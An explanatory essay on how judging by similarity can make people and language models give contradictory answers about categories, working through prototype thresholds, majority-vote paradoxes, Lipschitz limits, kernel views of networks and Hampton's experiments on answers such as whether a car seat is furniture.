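# Why models that group similar inputs can give contradictory answers: similarity, categories and borderline cases

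## Similarity, categories and what counts as a contradiction

A car seat is a kind of chair, and a chair is a kind of furniture, but many people who accept both statements deny that a car seat is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, got that set of answers from ten of twenty students. If "a chair is furniture" covers every chair, the three answers cannot all be true. Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, also give sets of answers that cannot all be true, and similarity is a leading possible explanation in both cases. People and models apply what they know about one thing to things that resemble it. Learning would be of little use otherwise, since no two chairs are identical. But two things that each resemble a third may not resemble each other. A car seat resembles a chair, and a chair has a fair amount in common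 with other furniture, but a car seat has almost nothing in common with a wardrobe.

### Representations, prototypes and thresholds

A model encodes each input as a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no meaning that anyone can name, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the first number measures how well a thing serves as a seat and the second how much it belongs in a home, each on a scale from 0 to 10. An armchair might get (6, 6) and a car seat (8, 2).

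Similarity is the closeness of two representations. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of vector a. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 and vectors at right angles a cosine of 0, whatever their lengths. For the car seat and the armchair the sum is (8×6 + 2×6) / (8.25 × 8.49), which comes to 0.86.

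A dining chair at (5, 6) and an office chair at (7, 6) form a cluster with the armchair. A cluster is a group of representations that lie close together, and every pair in this one has a cosine above 0.98. The centre of the cluster, here the average (6, 6), is the prototype of the category "chair". We can place the prototype of "furniture" at (2, 8), because wardrobes and bookcases belong in homes but nobody sits in them.

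The readout step turns a representation into an answer. In this example, it computes the cosine between an item and a prototype and returns "yes" if the cosine reaches the threshold of 0.8.

| Item | Representation | Cosine with "chair" | Cosine with "furniture" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dining chair | (5, 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Armchair | (6, 6) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Office chair | (7, 6) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
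| Car seat | (8, 2) | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Footstool | (1, 6) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Blanket chest | (1, 8) | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The chair prototype, which has the same numbers as the armchair, counts as furniture. The car seat counts as a chair but not as furniture. These are the students' three answers, and the arithmetic is correct.

The numbers are invented, but the parts are standard. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, argued that a prototype concept must have a representation of the class, a way of measuring similarity to it, and a threshold. Reading an answer from a language model is less straightforward. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an experimenter can take the probability of "yes" as the answer or ask the model to write a probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did both with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B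 and got noticeably different results.

### Typicality, borderline cases and taxonomies

An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and a chair is more typical furniture than a beanbag. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are quicker to confirm that typical items belong to their category and agree more about them, and language models reproduce human typicality ratings.

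In the geometry above, typicality is roughly closeness to the prototype. Membership is different, since a penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. Hampton reanalysed published judgements on everyday categories and found that typicality predicted yes-or-no membership almost perfectly for sports but much less well for fish. This is partly because whales look like fish, but people know that technically they are not. Some categories do not depend on resemblance at all. For example, a triangle is any closed figure with three straight sides.

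A borderline case is an item that is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside a category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on vagueness, describes these as doubtful cases that draw competing verdicts. They arise wherever a concept lacks a clear boundary. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives "tall" as a classic example, because there is no precise height at which a person becomes tall. Nouns have borderline cases too. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. On middling items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions.

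A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each category contains everything below it, with robins and sparrows under birds, and birds and whales under animals. Anyone who knows that robins are birds and that birds are animals can therefore work out that robins are animals without learning it separately. This kind of inference can fail when categories are based on prototypes, as the car seat example showed.

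### Property induction

Much of the evidence about how people and models use categories comes from property induction, which means inferring that one category has a property because another does. In a standard example from *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026), people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are far less sure about whales. *Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) defines the strength of such an argument as the degree to which believing the premise leads someone to believe the conclusion.

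An inductive argument's strength depends a great deal on how similar the premise and conclusion categories are. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviews experiments in which people more readily extended a fact about rabbits to dogs than to bears. A fact about a typical category member, such as a bluejay, also supported stronger conclusions than a fact about a less typical one, such as a goose. The typicality of the category in the conclusion made no difference.

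Experimenters studying how people generalize use "blank" properties, about which people know next to nothing, such as having sesamoid bones or catching a new disease on a small island. Asked whether sparrows have feathers, people would answer from memory, which would reveal little about how they generalize. Language models require stricter precautions, because their training data may pair almost any real animal with almost any real property. Sobotka and colleagues invented both the entities and their properties. Their training sentences had the form "bisder chubbles bragely", and the pattern of shared properties placed eight such entities in a tree. When they clustered one model's representations of the entities by cosine distance, they recovered the whole tree.

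The premises of an inductive inference can be true and its conclusion false. A model that extends a blank property from robins to sparrows may therefore be wrong, and a model that declines to extend it does not contradict itself. A model does contradict itself if it accepts that all birds have the property and that sparrows are birds, but denies that sparrows have it.

### Error, instability and contradiction

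An answer is wrong when it doesn't match the world, but wrong answers can still be consistent with each other. Someone who believes that whales are fish, that all fish have gills and that whales therefore have gills is wrong about whales twice without contradicting themselves. A contradiction is a set of answers that cannot all be true. At least one of them must be wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Li and colleagues could test for contradictions without an answer key because they only had to compare answers with each other.

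Instability means giving different answers to the same question when it is repeated or reworded. The students who changed their minds about bookends were unstable. Instability can look like contradiction, since a model that answered "Is a car seat furniture?" by tossing a coin would seem to contradict itself half the time. Repeating the questions helps to distinguish the two. Li and colleagues asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, every question twice and found inconsistencies about five times as large as its variation between repeats could explain. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of seven frontier models, found persistent incoherence tied to particular items, which is hard to explain by random variation. GPT-4 has shown both problems, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats as failures of two separate requirements, one on judgements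 of logically related events and one on repeated judgements of a single event.

Two near neighbours can also fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The footstool and the blanket chest in the table have almost the same representation, with a cosine above 0.99, yet the footstool counts as a chair at 0.81 and the chest does not at 0.79. The threshold may be badly placed, but both answers can be true, because no stated rule requires a chair to be a chest or a chest to be a chair. They contradict each other only if we add a further belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* calls tolerance, that if a vague word applies to one of two things that barely differ, it also applies to the other. Tolerance sounds harmless for a single pair, but in a row of people that starts with someone tall, where each person is a millimetre shorter than the last, it implies that everyone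 is tall.

Graded judgements are incoherent when no single probability distribution could produce them, as when a model puts the chance that a car seat is furniture at 0.8 and the chance that it isn't at 0.5. Incoherent degrees and contradictory yes-or-no answers often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.3 to "A and B". A single distribution could produce those numbers, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model answers yes to A, yes to B and no to "A and B", which is a contradiction. Conversely, 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation is incoherent, but the same threshold gives yes to the statement and no to its negation, which is consistent.

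### The four consistency rules

Inclusion is the simplest rule. If every A is a B, then

P(B) ≥ P(A)

so an object cannot be more likely to be a chair than to be furniture. As *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) puts it, a more specific event cannot be more probable than the broader event that contains it. With properties the direction turns round. Whatever is true of all birds is true of robins, so "robins have sesamoid bones" must be at least as probable as "all birds have sesamoid bones". Everything here hangs on the word "every", and Hampton thought that the students took "a chair is furniture" to mean only that chairs typically are.

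The conjunction rule sets limits on "A and B":

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit again follows from inclusion, since whatever is both A and B is A. The lower limit holds because P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and no probability can exceed 1. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.8, the probability of both must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, whether or not A and B are independent. Hampton reports that people deny that chess is a sport and then accept that it is "a sport which is a game", which breaks the upper limit. Recent language models seldom break it on direct tests. The five in *OptimismBench* (2026) did so on 0 to 10 per cent of English items.

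For negation the requirement is an equation:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Li and colleagues checked this on 480 pairs of questions, each pair asking about a statement and its negation. When they measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B's reply would begin with "yes", the two probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, they added up to about 1.05 on average.

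Transitivity is the rule that the car seat breaks: if X is a kind of Y and Y is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Z. Hampton cites a similar case from research on folk names for plants, where a scrub oak is an oak, an oak is a tree, and a scrub oak is not a tree. The probability form follows from the rules above. Both premises together have a probability of at least the conjunction's lower limit, and a conclusion cannot be less probable than premises that entail it, so

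P(X is a Z) ≥ P(X is a Y) + P(Y is a Z) − 1

Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each premise must be at least 90 per cent sure that a car seat is furniture, but someone who is only 60 per cent sure of each need only be at least 20 per cent sure. A hesitant person's yes-or-no answers can therefore break the rule even when the probabilities behind them follow it.

Researchers disagree about why models break these rules. Similarity itself may produce the contradictions, because each question gets its own comparison and nothing makes the comparisons agree. Or models may learn taxonomies and mix similarity in, which would fit the finding of *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) that taxonomy and similarity jointly explain how four models extend properties. A third possibility is that the knowledge is sound but the readout is inaccurate. There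 may also be no single stored judgement behind the answers. And if "chairs are furniture" is a generalization with exceptions, many of the contradictions may not be mistakes.

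## How judging by similarity can turn consistent examples into contradictory answers

A model can give contradictory answers even if the examples it learned from are all consistent and it makes no arithmetic errors. This can happen when it answers each question separately, by comparing the new item with items it already has answers for. This method can go wrong in at least four ways, which small invented examples can illustrate.

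### A vote among neighbours

For example, a model with no labels for electric scooters might have to decide whether one is a vehicle, whether it is powered, and whether it is a powered vehicle. The model finds the three most similar labeled items and gives their majority answer to each question. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| | Vehicle | Powered | Powered vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
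| Motorbike | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electric lawnmower | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Answer for the scooter | yes | yes | no |

Each known item's labels are consistent, but the answers about the scooter contradict each other, because anything that is powered and a vehicle is a powered vehicle.

The averages are coherent, because a single probability distribution produces all three. A neighbour drawn at random from the three is a vehicle with probability 2/3, powered with probability 2/3 and both with probability 1/3. Any weighted average of consistent labels is also coherent, as long as no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1 and every question uses the same weights. The contradiction appears only when a threshold of one half turns the averages into yes-or-no answers. Two neighbours are vehicles and two are powered, but they are not the same two, and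 the answers lose that information.

A stricter threshold can still produce the same contradiction. Suppose the model uses ten neighbours, of which eight are powered vehicles, one is a vehicle without power and one is powered but not a vehicle. The averages are 0.9 for "vehicle", 0.9 for "powered" and 0.8 for "powered vehicle", so a threshold of 0.9 again gives yes to the first two and no to the third.

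These contradictions cannot arise when all the neighbours have the same labels, because the model copies those labels. With a threshold of one half, it is enough for more than half of the neighbours to share all three labels. The model's answers about a moped surrounded by motorbikes will therefore be consistent. Its answers about the scooter may not be, because the scooter lies between clusters with different labels, as borderline cases tend to. A model that uses only the nearest neighbour also gives consistent answers, since it takes all three from one consistently labelled item. If that item were the lawnmower, the model would wrongly answer that the scooter is not a vehicle, but its three answers would not contradict each other.

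### The discursive dilemma

If we replace the neighbours with judges, this becomes a well-known puzzle about group decisions. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, describes a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, they did a certain thing and had a contractual duty not to do it. One judge accepts both points and finds the defendant liable. Another accepts only that the defendant did it, and the third accepts only that there was a duty, so both find the defendant not liable. By majority, the court holds that the defendant did it, had a duty not to do it, and is not liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma because any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons may face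 it.

Consulting more neighbours may not help. List calculated how often the contradiction occurs in different-sized groups of judges, assuming that they judge independently and that each is equally likely to hold any given set of views. The table gives some of the results, with neighbours in place of judges.

| Mix of examples around the item | 3 neighbours | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
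| 25% powered vehicles, 25% unpowered vehicles, 25% other powered things, 25% neither | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55% powered vehicles, 20% unpowered vehicles, 20% other powered things, 5% neither | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| 33% powered vehicles, 33% unpowered vehicles, 33% other powered things, 1% neither | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows the scooter's situation. Three neighbours produce the contradiction only if there is one of each kind, but a large sample almost always reflects the three-way split, and applying a threshold to that split gives contradictory answers. Where powered vehicles are in the majority, the risk of contradiction rises at first as the sample grows, then falls until a large enough sample removes it. These figures are only a guide to real models, because their neighbours are not independent draws.

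Neighbours can also disagree without making the majority answers contradictory. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority judgements stay consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who accepts is on one side of everyone who rejects. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question. Suppose we replace the electric lawnmower with a hand mower, which is neither powered nor a vehicle. The line runs from motorbike to bicycle to hand mower, so the majority answers are the bicycle's labels. The electric lawnmower doesn't fit in such a line because it is powered but not a vehicle, while the bicycle is a vehicle but not powered.

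Voting cannot produce every kind of contradiction. According to *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the theory of group judgement, majority votes can contradict each other only if the questions allow a set of three or more answers that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection from it can. Two answers are not enough, because two majorities always have at least one member in common, and that member would have to hold both answers. So if every chair among a model's examples is also labelled "furniture", a vote can never make a car seat a chair but not furniture, because every neighbour that counts towards "chair" also counts towards "furniture". The students' answers about the car seat therefore need a different explanation.

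The same problem can arise without majority voting, and even within one person's beliefs. In the lottery paradox, a person knows that one of 100 tickets will win and believes anything that is at least 95 per cent likely. They therefore believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) proves that, apart from limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs can meet four reasonable-looking requirements at once. One is that whether a person believes a statement should depend only on their degree of belief in that statement.

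Giving up that requirement avoids the contradiction, and courts can do so in two ways. They can vote on the two grounds and deduce the verdict, or vote on the verdict alone. In List's example, the defendant is liable under the first procedure but not under the second. A model that deduced "powered vehicle" from its answers about "vehicle" and "powered" would be consistent about the scooter, but it would no longer be using similarity to decide whether the scooter is a powered vehicle.

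### Similarity weakens along a chain

A readout could also decide whether one thing is a kind of another directly from how close their representations are. Suppose it says yes when the cosine is at least 0.7, and that "car seat" has a cosine of 0.8 with "chair", which has a cosine of 0.8 with "furniture". A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The angle between "car seat" and "furniture" can therefore be as large as 74 degrees, and its cosine as low as

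0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28

The representations (1, 0) for "car seat", (0.8, 0.6) for "chair" and (0.28, 0.96) for "furniture" have exactly these cosines. The readout classifies a car seat as a chair and a chair as furniture, but not a car seat as furniture, so this time similarity reproduces the students' answers.

It does not take the worst case to get them. The third cosine is in general

0.64 + 0.36 cos φ

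where φ is the angle between the direction in which "car seat" departs from "chair" and the direction in which "furniture" departs from it. If the two depart in opposite directions, cos φ is −1 and the result is 0.28. If the directions have nothing to do with each other, which in a space of thousands of dimensions usually means that they are almost at right angles, the result is about 0.64. That is still below the threshold. The third answer is a yes only if car seats and furniture differ from chairs in partly the same way.

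Raising the threshold to a higher value t does not guarantee transitivity either. If A and B have a cosine of t, and so do B and C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as 2t² − 1, which is less than t for any positive threshold below 1. Similarity can fall further over longer chains. Even if each category in a taxonomy has a cosine of 0.95 with the one above it, the category five steps up can have a representation at right angles to the first.

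The weak point of this example is that cosines are symmetric. A readout that relied on nothing else would have to accept that furniture is a kind of chair. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, review more flexible measures, which pass the two representations through a learned matrix W:

S(x, y) = xᵀWy

With a suitable W, x can be more similar to y than y is to x. In one experiment, allowing this asymmetry improved predictions of which bird pictures people would judge most alike. Such a readout could accept that chairs are furniture and reject that furniture is chairs, but the formula doesn't guarantee that its answers will be transitive.

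### A separate prototype for each question

In the vote, the graded scores were coherent, and applying the threshold produced the contradiction. The scores themselves can be incoherent when a model compares the item with a different prototype for each question.

Let the prototype of "vehicle" be A = (1, 0) and that of "powered" be B = (0, 1). For "powered vehicle" the model uses their average, (0.5, 0.5). An item midway between A and B has these cosines:

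| Prototype | Cosine with the item |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Powered (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Powered vehicle (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |

The conjunction scores higher than either of its parts, which no probability distribution allows. A threshold of 0.8 classifies the item as a powered vehicle, but not as powered and not as a vehicle. Converting cosines into probabilities does not help if all three questions use the same strictly increasing function. The result also does not depend on A and B being at right angles. If their cosine is c, an item midway between them scores √((1 + c)/2) on each, which is below 1 unless the two prototypes point the same way.

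In *Concepts as Prototypes*, Hampton similarly explains that people give contradictory answers about chess because they combine the prototypes of "sport" and "game" instead of intersecting the two sets.

Trained networks place items with two labels between the items that have only one of those labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, studied image classifiers that learn from pictures with one or more labels. Late in training, the representations of all pictures with the same labels converge towards a single point. The point for pictures of a bird and a cat is a scaled average of the points for birds and for cats. The paper also proves that this arrangement is optimal in a simplified model where training can place the final representations anywhere.

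A picture of a bird and a cat matches "bird and cat" perfectly but matches "bird" only in part. The network can still answer consistently if it uses a lower threshold for single labels than for pairs, because it can then say yes to "bird", "cat" and "bird and cat". A contradiction arises only if the picture's similarities to all the prototypes are treated as probabilities on the same scale.

### Near neighbours that need opposite answers

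"A car seat is furniture" and "a car seat is not furniture" differ by one word, so a model may well give them similar representations. But if one has a probability of 0.9, the other must have 0.1. A readout can produce both probabilities only if its output changes steeply enough over the short distance between the two representations.

Suppose that its output f changes by at most L for each unit of distance between representations:

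|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

Mathematicians call the smallest such L the Lipschitz constant. If L is 2 and two inputs are 0.1 apart, their outputs can differ by at most 0.2. If a statement scores 0.9, its negation therefore scores at least 0.7, and the two scores add up to at least 1.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts both. If the statement scores 0.1 instead, its negation scores at most 0.3, and the model rejects both.

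The readout could still be coherent, but only by giving uncertain answers. If its two outputs add up to 1 and differ by at most 0.2, both must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. To give 0.9 and 0.1, the model would need either a distance of 0.4 or an L of 8.

This is the strongest of the four arguments because, if its two premises hold, it shows that a confident model must be incoherent, not just that it might be. One premise is that statements lie close to their negations, which experiments on language models would need to test. The pairs in which Qwen3.8-27B rejected both statements fit the argument, but they could have other causes.

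The other premise is that L is small. Engineers sometimes limit L on purpose. *AdaKerNet* (2026), a prediction system built on large multimodal models, controls the Lipschitz constant of the step that extracts features from its input, and the paper reports that this control improved predictions in its experiments. But an ordinary network has no small built-in limit on L, so its output can change sharply between two almost identical inputs.

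### Where real systems work this way

Psychologists have built models that work almost exactly like the vote. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes a neural network designed to learn categories as people do. It has one internal unit for each training example, and the unit's activity falls off exponentially as the new item gets further from that example. The score of a category is a weighted sum of these activities:

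score(category) = Σⱼ wⱼ × similarity(item, exampleⱼ)

Models of this type, which compare items with stored examples and not with a prototype, are called exemplar models.

When neighbours are weighted by similarity, one that is close enough can determine every answer by itself. If the motorbike has 60 per cent of the total weight and the other two neighbours have 20 per cent each, the scooter scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so all three answers are yes. If the weights are 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the scores are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, so the third answer becomes no and the answers contradict each other again.

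ALCOVE also learns its weights, which may be negative, and negative weights can make the graded scores incoherent too. For example, weights of 0.7 for the motorbike, −0.2 for the bicycle and 0.5 for a hand mower add up to 1, but "powered vehicle" scores 0.7 and "vehicle" only 0.5, even though every powered vehicle is a vehicle.

The same kind of sum appears in a much wider class of systems. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine predicts by adding up its training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that neural networks trained in the standard way, by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error, also predict in approximately this way. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the parameters affected the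 outputs for both in similar ways during training.

This result is exact only when the training steps are infinitely small, and Domingos leaves open how well it holds otherwise. The weight of each training example also varies with the input, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, so a network can be a sum over its examples without behaving anything like a simple vote.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that in some kernel methods, each output depends only on the training labels for that same output. The "powered vehicle" score would then depend only on the "powered vehicle" labels, not on the labels for "vehicle" or "powered". The book treats this as a limitation of kernel methods. Deep networks need not have it, because their outputs depend on shared layers that training on any of the labels can change.

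For language models, the closest parallel is learning from examples in a prompt. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model given labelled examples answers a new case by averaging their labels, giving more weight to examples that are more similar to the new case. They tested this on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, mainly by having it classify film reviews as positive or negative. Language models draw on earlier text through "attention heads", each of which assigns a weight to every earlier word. Han and colleagues used these weights to average the labels in the prompt. For some heads in the middle and later layers, the result matched the model's answer up to 89.2 per cent of the time.

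That is good evidence that something like a vote happens inside GPT-J, at least on this task. But GPT-J's answers depend on the order of the examples, which would not affect a vote. Models also perform surprisingly well when the labels in the prompt are random. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory explains neither fact.

The link to attention is firmer. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that standard attention has the same form as an established statistical method for averaging known values, weighted by similarity. The weights are always positive and add up to 1. If an attention head averaged consistent labels with the same weights for every question, its scores would be coherent, and a contradiction could arise only from applying a threshold to them.

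But the weights depend on the wording of the question as well as on the item. Suppose that "Is it a vehicle?" spreads the weight evenly over the motorbike, the bicycle and the lawnmower, while "Is it a powered vehicle?" puts 0.8 on the motorbike and 0.1 on each of the others. The item then scores 0.67 for "vehicle" and 0.8 for "powered vehicle", which is incoherent even though both scores come from the same consistently labelled examples.

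Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, can also come close to kernel prediction. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens when a penalty keeps the parameters near their original values. Earlier work found that it doesn't always happen without the penalty, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse at the task.

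Image classifiers compare each input with something like a prototype in their last step. They multiply the final representation x by a list of weights wᵢ for each category and turn the results into probabilities:

P(category i) = exp(x · wᵢ) / Σₖ exp(x · wₖ)

In the networks that Pengyu Li and colleagues studied, the weights for a category come to point in the same direction as the average representation of its single-label members. It may matter little whether we describe such a system in terms of prototypes or stored examples. Battleday and colleagues report that prototype models and stored-example models predicted how people categorize natural photographs about equally well when both used representations from image networks.

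The formula's probabilities must add up to 1 across the categories. If "chair" and "furniture" are both on the list and "chair" gets 0.9, "furniture" can get at most 0.1. These probabilities indicate which single label fits best, and they break the inclusion rule only if they are read as probabilities of membership.

### Clustering permits contradictions but does not force them

All four examples take the representations as given, but training changes them and can move apart inputs that need different answers. ALCOVE does this by learning how much attention to give each dimension. If four items sit at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one category and the two on the right in another, the network learns to weight horizontal differences more and vertical ones less. This makes items in the same category more similar and items in different categories less similar. Image classifiers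 go further and learn whatever transformation of the input best separates the categories.

The same adjustment would remove the contradiction between the statement and its negation. If training increased the distance between them from 0.1 to 0.4, a readout with L = 2 could give them 0.9 and 0.1.

A flexible enough readout could also fit the labels without changing the representations. Some kernel machines can reproduce any labels for a finite set of items, whether the labels follow a taxonomy or are completely arbitrary, as long as no two items have exactly the same representation. A model that judges by similarity can therefore still be consistent about everything in its training data.

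Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, point out that judging by similarity can give exactly the same answers as any rule, if two inputs are defined as perfectly similar when the rule gives the same answer for both and completely dissimilar when it does not. But they add that a measure of similarity derived from the answers does not explain them. To blame a contradiction on similarity, a researcher has to measure the similarity independently of the answers.

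Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a system matches a new item with what it has stored. A rule's condition is either met or not, whereas similarity comes in degrees. The rule "if it is powered and a vehicle, it is a powered vehicle" applies to the scooter once the model accepts both conditions, however little the scooter looks like a motorbike.

Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can give contradictory answers for new items. A similarity-weighted average whose weights fall off very quickly with distance reproduces the labels of the motorbike, the bicycle and the lawnmower almost exactly. But for a scooter equally far from all three, the weights are equal however quickly they fall off, so the averages are again 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

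One remedy that still relies on similarity also works for new items. Instead of giving each label its own threshold, Pengyu Li and colleagues compare a picture with the point for each combination of labels and choose the nearest combination. They found this more accurate than the usual method of deciding each label separately. For the scooter, the answer would be the motorbike's labels, the bicycle's, the lawnmower's or "none of these", and each of those is consistent. The difficulty is the number of combinations, because ten independent labels already have more than a thousand, and people can ask a language model about any statement they can put into words.

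## People and language models on the same category questions

The examples of contradictions so far mostly used invented numbers. Psychologists have asked people real category questions since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently asked language models similar ones. If similarity causes the contradictions in both, people and models should tend to contradict themselves on the same questions.

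### Doubtful items

The students in *Natural categories* disagreed with each other and changed their answers between sessions mostly on moderately typical items, such as bookends. A separate group of 24 students rated typicality on a scale up to 10. In one list, at most 3 per cent of answers went against the majority for items rated above 9.2, compared with 47 per cent for an item rated 6.9.

A threshold would produce this pattern if people's sense of similarity varied a little from one session to the next. Suppose a student says yes to an item with probability p on each occasion. If the occasions are independent, the two answers differ with probability

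2p(1 − p)

which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.02 when p is 0.99. Small variations cannot carry an item across the threshold if it starts far away.

The threshold account also predicts that people will accept a more typical item at least as often as a less typical one. Hampton (1998) tested this on the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that most items followed the predicted curve. The exceptions included things that look like one kind but are another, such as whales, which look like fish, as well as unfamiliar items and things that people merely associate with a category.

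The psychologist Lance Rips had argued that an object can belong to one category while being more similar to another. In one of his experiments, people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a range of such pairs, 69 per cent found the object more similar to the kind with a fixed size, such as quarters, but 63 per cent put it in the kind with a variable size, such as pizzas. Hampton replied that the two categories may have different similarity thresholds. An object that scores 0.7 for similarity to quarters and 0.6 for similarity to pizzas would be classed as a pizza if the threshold were 0.9 for quarters and 0.5 for pizzas.

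That reply does not work for another of Rips's experiments, in which a bird-like creature turned into an insect-like one. When hazardous chemicals caused the change, people found the result more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird, so the creature's history mattered as well as its appearance. People don't always go by history, though. Hampton described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet, and only a third of people said it was really a zebra. Similarity can explain answers like these only if it covers parentage and function as well as looks, which is how Hampton defines it.

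### Triples that cannot all be true

A student who changes an answer between sessions is not necessarily inconsistent at any one time. Hampton looked for contradictions directly in the 1982 experiments that included the car seat. Twenty students judged whether each of 80 objects belonged to a particular group (beds, chairs, lamps, shelves or cases), whether the object was furniture, and whether the group was furniture. In 22 per cent of the cases where a student counted the group as furniture, the student put the object in the group but denied that it was furniture. Another experiment, with 22 other students, eight broad categories and 121 objects, gave a figure of 21 per cent.

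These figures do not show how often people contradict themselves in daily life. Hampton picked the objects so that about a quarter would produce the contradiction if the students shared Hampton's intuitions, and the students mostly did.

Careless answers could also produce contradictions, but those would be spread randomly across objects. Hampton checked this by comparing two halves of the data and found contradictions about the same objects in both. The exceptions were shelves in the first experiment and vegetables and saws in the second. The table lists some of the objects.

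| Object | Member of | Which students counted as | Students who accepted both but denied that the object belonged to the broader category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flick-knife | Knives | Kitchen utensils | 22 of 22 |
| Vulture | Birds | Pets | 17 of 17 |
| Car wing mirror | Mirrors | Furniture | 15 of 15 |
| Car headlight | Lamps | Furniture | 15 of 18 |
| Canoe | Vehicles | Machines | 16 of 22 |
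| Car seat | Chairs | Furniture | 10 of 20 |

The students agreed without hesitation that a wing mirror is a mirror and that it isn't furniture, so this contradiction doesn't come from a borderline case. Unstable answers and contradictory answers can therefore occur on different items.

One objection is that some of these words have two meanings. Perhaps a car's headlight is a "lamp" in one sense, and only lamps in another sense are furniture. Hampton reasoned that students who avoided the contradiction would then do so by using the furniture sense and denying that the headlight is a lamp. For the 44 objects on which between 25 and 75 per cent of students contradicted themselves, 230 of the other answers placed the object in neither category, but 232 placed it in both. So double meanings could explain about half of these objects at most. They don't explain the car seat, because eight students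 called it both a chair and furniture and only one called it neither. But this check cannot rule out double meanings for the flick-knife, the vulture or the wing mirror, since no student avoided the contradiction on those.

In the second experiment, after the students had judged all the counterexamples, Hampton asked them again whether vehicles are machines, birds are pets and so on. They didn't change their answers or become less confident. This is one reason Hampton thought they had never meant "every".

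### Tools which are also weapons

People also break the conjunction rule. In an experiment Hampton published in 1988, people judged whether items belonged to each of two categories, such as tools and weapons, and a week later whether they belonged to both. Someone who says a razor is a tool but not a weapon, and then accepts it as "a tool which is also a weapon", has overextended the conjunction. Accepting it as a tool and as a weapon but not as both is called underextension.

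In *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990) repeated the experiment with Hampton's materials. Their eight students overextended the conjunction in 15.6 per cent of answers and underextended it in 2.9 per cent. Weapons and tools produced the most overextensions, 29 in 128 answers. One student denied that a mynah bird was a pet or a bird, but accepted it as a pet which is also a bird.

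Students may have changed their minds in the week between the sessions, which could create apparent contradictions. But changes of mind should produce the two kinds of error equally often. Suppose a student accepts "both" exactly when they would accept each part at that moment. If the chance of accepting both parts is the same in the two weeks, moves from "both" to "not both" must be as common as moves in the other direction.

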